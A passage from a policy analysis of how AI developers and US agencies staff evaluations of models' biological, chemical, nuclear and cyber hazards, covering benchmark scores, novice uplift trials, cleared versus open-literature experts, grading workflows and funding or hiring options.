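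The best-known test by experts working from open literature is the Virology Capabilities Test, the 322-question test mentioned earlier. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released it in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover how to carry out laboratory methods or what went wrong with an experiment. Many questions include images, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

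Each question lists several statements, and an answer gets credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. This strict rule helps explain why the virologists averaged only 22.1%, though they knew much more than that score suggests. An expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get all the statements in a six-statement question right only about 22% of the time.

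A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes Beam, an open-weight model released in November, gives an expert average of 21.1% on those 107. Beam scored 52%, and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open models in the comparison, scored 56.4%. On the six-statement example, a score of 52% would mean judging about 90% of statements correctly.

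On the version with images, Anthropic reports scores of 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 with an older version of the testing software, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Models now outscore experts by so much that the expert score is no longer a useful pass mark. Another SecureBio test has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider likely weapons. A score of 31% beats the median expert, who answered only questions in their own area. Reflection AI found that the weakest of its 13 models scored 48.3% and the best, Beam, scored 61%.

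Open-literature experts have also judged longer pieces of work. In Anthropic's crop protection exercise, the graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed problems that the model hadn't mentioned, including a trade-off between several resistance genes. This suggests that a model can make up for much of the difference between two kinds of expert, though it doesn't show that a model can make up for a lack of access to classified files, which presumably weren't in its training data.

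Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant.

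Mowshowitz doubts that this method would show in advance when a model will overcome these weaknesses. Experts who don't know which obstacle has stopped past attackers seem especially likely to miss that moment. MCNAIR, which published the outside review of Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons rests mostly on failures of this kind observed during red-teaming.

Another approach is to have novices answer the same questions with and without a model, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). This requires no secret information, but it can still understate how much a model helps. In one long virology task, the organisers gave novices the published paper that described the key method. A model might otherwise have helped them find that paper.

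### A trial with 153 novices

High test scores don't prove that a model can help a beginner at a laboratory bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

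Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. Across all the tasks, the team estimated that having a model made success at a typical task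 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants had trouble getting the right help. Models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models were also from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how much Mythos 5.2 could help a beginner.

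National security experts were among the advisers who commented on the design and approved publication, but the tasks and pass marks came from ordinary biology. A trial like this can show, without any classified input, whether people get further with a model, where they get stuck and how well test scores predict practical skill. But it can't establish whether the harmless tasks include the step at which real weapons programmes failed. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project.

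Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial on paper. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too firm, because the trial had no group working without a model and one beginner in ten did far better than the rest. A trial of this size can easily miss uplift that only a few people get, and those few may be the ones who matter for risk.

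Two outside influenza experts helped to write the marking scheme's 14 requirements, but the organisers left out several other important ones because a complete list could have helped an attacker. A participant who met one of the omitted requirements would have got no credit for it. Experts can therefore face limits on what they write down even when none of it is classified.

### The comparison nobody has published

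Nobody appears to have published a study in which cleared and uncleared experts judge the same model outputs. The closest public example is NNSA's check of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but it compared specialists with software.

A suitable experiment could use 200 answers from several models, with 50 in each of the four fields. In each field, three cleared specialists and three open-literature experts with similar practical experience would independently rate every answer. They would estimate the chance that the method it describes works, name the obstacle most likely to stop it, and judge how much the answer would help an attacker.

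The cleared specialists would rate everything twice, first from memory and then after reading the relevant files. The change between the two ratings would show what the files add. A difference between their first ratings and those of the experts without clearances would be harder to interpret, because it could come from experience or from secrets the cleared specialists remember.

The experiment shouldn't assume that the cleared specialists are right, so some of the answers should concern harmless methods that a laboratory can try, or exploits that a researcher can run on a test computer. A developer would want to know if the files had led the specialists to the wrong verdict on those.

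At half an hour per rating, the cleared specialists would spend 600 hours in total and the open-literature experts 300. The 600 hours are about a sixth of the yearly time estimated earlier for the biology work that benefits most from closed knowledge. That is a large share, but the results could show whether experts without clearances could do some of that work.

If cleared specialists rated 100 of the answers as dangerous and the open-literature experts missed ten of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. The figures for a single field would be much less certain, so a useful test for nuclear weapons alone would need more answers. Agencies could publish the totals but probably not the individual verdicts, because a list of answers that looked more dangerous to people who had read the files would show readers where the secrets are.

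### What they can take over in each field

Open-literature experts are most useful where they can check for themselves whether an answer is right. The table shows the likely division of work.

| Field | Work they can take over | Work that still needs cleared specialists | Likely error without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Running exploits, judging how reliable they are | Checking whether agencies or foreign attackers already have the flaw | Misjudging how urgent the threat is |
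| Biological | Writing questions, grading laboratory procedures, running trials with harmless stand-ins | Comparing plans with state programmes, ranking scenarios using intelligence | Missing the moment when a model solves the decisive step |
| Chemical | Checking ingredients, reactions and toxicity | Judging storage and spread against closed records | Overrating a plan that fails after production |
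| Nuclear | Testing published physics, maintaining classifiers | Writing hard design questions and marking the answers | Believing a useless design or dismissing a correct one |

A security researcher can run a model's exploit to see whether it works, but that won't show her whether a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw. If one is, the model adds less to that country's abilities than she thinks, and fixing the flaw is more urgent. Her assessment is also less reliable for equipment she can't safely test, such as the controls of a working power station.

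Biologists can't ethically test a pandemic virus on people, so they depend on stand-ins and judgement. They need help from cleared colleagues most when choosing scenarios and deciding what a change in an AI model's abilities means.

Chemists without weapons experience may overrate a plan that would fail in storage or in the open air, and there is too little public information on those stages for them to catch the error. A developer that makes this mistake may needlessly block some legitimate chemistry questions, but that is much less serious than missing a workable plan.

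An uncleared physicist may think a fluent answer about weapon design is dangerous when an insider would know at once that it was useless, and she may mistake a correct detail for a guess. Practice wouldn't solve this, because a physicist who became good enough to correct the model's design might create Restricted Data in her own notes, which she couldn't lawfully show to the developer.

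## What would make the supply go further?

Cleared specialists could do more if they worked alongside experts who use the open literature and took only the tasks that need non-public knowledge. Most published proposals would instead increase the number of cleared people through reserves, fellowships, bigger budgets or outside assessors. Some of these could help, but mixed teams would probably save more of the specialists' time, and sooner, because they need no new clearances.

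### A few cleared people on a larger team

In a mixed team, cleared specialists choose the threat scenarios and turn them into instructions that the rest of the team can read. Open-literature experts question the model and grade its answers, and cleared specialists check some of the grades. NNSA's specialists did something similar when they helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. An agency that already employs cleared specialists could probably start within weeks, though foreign members might need export licences unless the government grants the exemption OpenAI wants.

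Suppose 1,000 model answers need grading and each takes half an hour. Cleared specialists would need 500 hours to grade them all. If two open-literature experts grade every answer separately, and cleared specialists check only the 10% that the graders dispute or find borderline, the cleared specialists need 50 hours. The two graders spend 1,000 hours, so total labour roughly doubles, but open-literature experts are much easier to find.

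The risk is that both graders pass a dangerous answer as harmless, so no cleared specialist sees it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers are dangerous and each grader misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, they would both miss about two of the dangerous answers and disagree on about 16. But if they have read the same journals and lack the same fact, they could miss the same ten and disagree on none. Each grader would be as accurate as before, but the results would show no sign of the missed answers. This is most likely with answers that only classified information would show to be dangerous.

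The remedy is for cleared specialists to check a random sample of the undisputed answers. In this example, both graders passed 860 answers as harmless, including the ten dangerous ones.

| Random checks among the 860 | Cleared hours in total | Cleared hours saved | Chance of finding at least one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 0% |
| 50 | 75 | 425 | 45% |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 71% |
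| 200 | 150 | 350 | 93% |

Two hundred checks would typically find only two or three of the ten. But the cleared specialists would then know that the graders have a blind spot and could search for similar answers. They might not be allowed to explain the blind spot to the graders, in which case they would have to grade that type of answer themselves.

Sampling wouldn't be enough on its own. By the earlier estimate, the biology work that benefits most from closed knowledge would take cleared specialists 3,520 hours a year, including 960 hours of grading. Cutting the grading to 30%, as in the table's last row, would reduce the total to 2,848 hours. The 12 or so cleared pathogen researchers who might have time could provide only 2,304.

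Sharing scenarios would save more. Choosing them takes 2,000 of the 3,520 hours because five developers each do it separately. One cleared group could write a set for all five in 400 hours, and the yearly total would fall to 1,248 hours, a little over half of what the 12 researchers could provide. But a mistake in the shared set would affect every developer's assessment, so each developer should still write some scenarios of its own.

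### Using AI models as graders

An AI model could replace one of the two open-literature graders, which would cut human grading from 1,000 hours to 500. This would cost little, and a developer could start immediately. However, the AI grader was probably trained on much the same literature as the model it is grading, so the two may make the same mistakes. Disagreements between a human expert and an AI grader may be more informative than disagreements between two copies of the same model.

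An AI grader could be more valuable on a classified network, where it could compare all 1,000 answers with the files of an old weapons programme and pass the closest matches to a cleared specialist. This could find dangerous answers that the other graders had agreed were harmless. But an agency would have to give the model access to files that very few people may see, and cleared staff would need to test how many matches it missed.

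The computers needed for a model to grade answers against classified weapons files may become easier to get. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and an "AI test range", if Congress provides the money. No agency appears to have announced that it uses a model for this kind of grading.

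### A reserve of cleared experts

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would vet outside experts in advance and train them together, and they would keep their normal jobs until called up in a crisis. Vetting would still take eight months, but it would be finished before the experts were needed.

Vetting specialists is cheap compared with paying for their time. The Institute for Law & AI, which helped to produce the proposal, says a first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000. Clearing 100 people would cost at least $500,000, not counting their pay or training. Reservists would be special government employees, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days' work a year. A biologist who helped for two days a month would work 24 days a year, well within that limit.

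The proposal is for emergencies, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, and most of the skills it lists are in AI engineering. A reserve for hazard assessment would need more virologists and weapons chemists, and would call them up for major model releases. Regular work would also help contractors' staff keep their clearances, because those who go more than 24 months without access to classified information need new ones.

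The June memorandum gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to start work on a similar reserve. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website. A spokesperson said staff had published it by mistake, according to Wolfram's *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026).

The draft asked for technology workers from private companies who would advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Applicants had to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already be cleared when they apply, a university virologist who has never had a clearance couldn't join, and the reserve will make cleared people easier to find without adding to their number.

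Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea untested and expects trouble with clearance times, intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay. By early December there was no public sign that the reserve had any members, so its usefulness for testing models is still unknown.

### Contracts signed in advance

An agency could also contract with several firms before it needs their experts. Under an indefinite delivery contract, the agency agrees on terms first and orders work later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used such contracts for disasters. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests "zero-hour" arrangements, in which cleared experts stay on retainer until an agency needs them.

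Setting up an indefinite delivery contract generally takes several months or more. Experts the institute interviewed thought an agency could then place each order within weeks, or one to two months at most. Even this could use up the 30 days the government may have with a new model, so the agency should place the order before the model arrives.

Contractors are exempt from some of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which makes contract work attractive to people who own shares in technology companies. But contractors may only advise on decisions reserved for the government, and an agency must keep enough experts of its own to judge their work and suggest alternatives. A contract could give CAISI ten more biologists for a busy month, but it couldn't replace CAISI's own biology team. No agency appears to have announced a standby contract of this kind for testing AI models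 on biological, chemical or nuclear hazards.

### Fellowships

Fellowships can bring people into government faster than normal hiring, but like AISI's hiring approvals, they don't shorten vetting. A fellow on a one-year term who waited the industry average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance would have 122 days left to use it. Fellowships work best for unclassified jobs or people who are already cleared.

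Horizon, which places technical experts in policy jobs, launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026. Opportunity Desk lists a July deadline and full-time posts in executive branch offices, starting "as soon as possible". The regular fellowship is much slower. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes training, matching and placement that run from January to the summer of 2027.

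Regular fellows earn between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year for one or two years, according to Rutgers. The top of that range is close to the usual limit on civil service pay, so fellowships could attract experienced scientists, though not by outbidding AI companies. Horizon points out that some agencies with important AI duties have only a handful of people working on AI, so one more expert can make a noticeable difference.

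The government's own programme, US Tech Force, is much larger. OPM announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 people a year. It is aimed mainly at early-career technologists, who could build and run tests but mostly wouldn't know how a weapons programme fails. Recruits go through the normal clearance process, although agencies promised to handle their cases efficiently, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025).

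The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* recommends that Congress fund agencies to hire the fellows and that OPM match fellows to agencies so the agencies don't compete for the same people. For hazard assessment, OPM would also need to recruit outside software engineering. Neither Horizon nor OPM appears to have published how many of their recruits now test models, so it's too early to say whether either programme has eased the shortage.

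### More money for CAISI

The Institute for Progress, a research organisation, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and standards, and that $84 million would cover all the centre's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The largest of those tasks, at $24.6 million, is developing evaluations and standards.

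The plan allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for grants and outside contracts. In the larger version, that 10% is about $7 million, enough to buy 35,000 hours of specialists' time at an assumed $200 an hour. This is slightly more than the higher of the two earlier estimates for all biology testing. In the $26 million version, the 10% would buy about 11,000 hours, close to the lower estimate. CAISI would have to spend some of the money on other fields, but a modest budget could evidently buy a lot of open-literature expertise.

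Money would do less for classified work. The institute expects other agencies, such as the Energy and Homeland Security departments, to help develop the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and paying those agencies wouldn't free their specialists from other duties.

The institute's estimate may also be too low for biology. The institute assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but OpenAI and Anthropic are already retiring or reconsidering some of theirs.

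The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but CAISI still wasn't hiring at the end of September. The institute also suggests moving money from elsewhere in NIST or drawing on a Commerce Department fund meant for one-off costs. Either could be quicker than waiting for Congress, though the fund is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

CAISI could also borrow university scientists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency share the cost with the university. The law excludes for-profit employers, so AI companies can't lend staff this way, but that matters little if CAISI mainly needs virologists. Even the faster hiring routes, like this one, routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

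### Research centres as assessors

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the NSA and its partner agencies checks how those agencies apply the classified hacking benchmark. She wants federally funded research centres to do the testing.

The Defense Department would assign each model to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and report whether it exceeded each part of the benchmark. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The government checks commercial cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors doing the tests and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

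Liu roughly estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, though the department could start with a smaller one-year pilot. The later budgets would pay for at most 57 to 143 people at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. That would be a large increase over CAISI's 30 or so staff, but the centres would have to hire the extra people or take them off other projects. The handover could also take several of the 30 days available for a review.

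The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so an AI developer can't easily buy their approval. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres Liu names and also includes the NSA. A centre that criticised the benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. The plan would still give the NSA a useful second opinion on hacking, but it would do little for biology, because Liu recommends the centres for their experience in AI and cybersecurity. She published the proposal on 9 October 2026, and the Defense Department doesn't appear to have adopted it.

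### Clearing the developers' own staff

If a developer's engineers had clearances, the NSA could tell them which classified task their model had completed, so they would know what to fix. Clearing 30 people would cost the government at least $150,000, which is very little compared with the salaries AI companies pay. The company would also need a facility clearance and a secure room, and would probably wait about eight months for its first new Top Secret holder.

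According to a June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, cleared AI specialists already help to evaluate commercial models and make them more secure under an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic. The arrangement existed despite the president's February order against using Anthropic's technology. The June memorandum directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include joint red-teaming. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA appears to have said how many people take part in their arrangement or whether the work has changed a model.

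Only citizens can normally get these clearances, so the company would have to divide its team much as AISI does. Past drug use could exclude others. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others may overlook use from several years ago. A consistent rule would take little to introduce and might encourage more people in Silicon Valley to apply.

A cleared engineer who learns that her model has solved a secret problem may not be allowed to explain the fix to her colleagues. Clearances would help most if the agency decided in advance what she could tell them. For example, it might let her say which type of request to block but not why.

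### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

Members of a reserve drawn from AI companies could be asked to test their employers' products. Defense One (2025) reported that about 20 companies, including Meta and xAI, had agreed to let employees take temporary government jobs through Tech Force. The draft reserve website promised to keep volunteers away from matters involving their employers. But volunteers who tested a rival's model could benefit if the government delayed it, and might learn the rival's secrets. Wolfram quotes Dan Meyer, a lawyer, as saying of unpaid government roles that "it has been tried, and it has been difficult".

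Agencies can reduce the problem by keeping company staff away from sensitive information and decisions. For biology and chemistry, they could also recruit mostly from universities. A virologist doesn't need to work for an AI company to judge a laboratory procedure, and she is less likely than company staff to own shares in one.

Industry money creates a similar conflict for CAISI. The Institute for Progress supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to collect money from companies and philanthropies for NIST's work. The institute wants Congress to keep paying for CAISI's core work, but a company-funded fellowship could still supply the testers. The foundation could reasonably accept industry money for training and equipment while barring AI developers from paying for testers.

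Using more cleared people could also mean that fewer outsiders see the results. In August the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part in its reviews, DiMolfetta reports. Detailed results might show attackers what to try, but a mixed team could still publish how many answers it graded, how many the cleared specialists checked and how often they changed the grade. If the numbers were very small, the agency could combine the figures for several models before publishing them.

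Experts who join a reserve may have to publish less. A biologist who read compartmented intelligence as a reservist might have to submit her later articles for prepublication review. Even if she served only 24 days a year, that review could make her a slower, more cautious public critic for the rest of her career. Agencies should therefore leave some of the best open-literature experts uncleared, even if they are willing to join.
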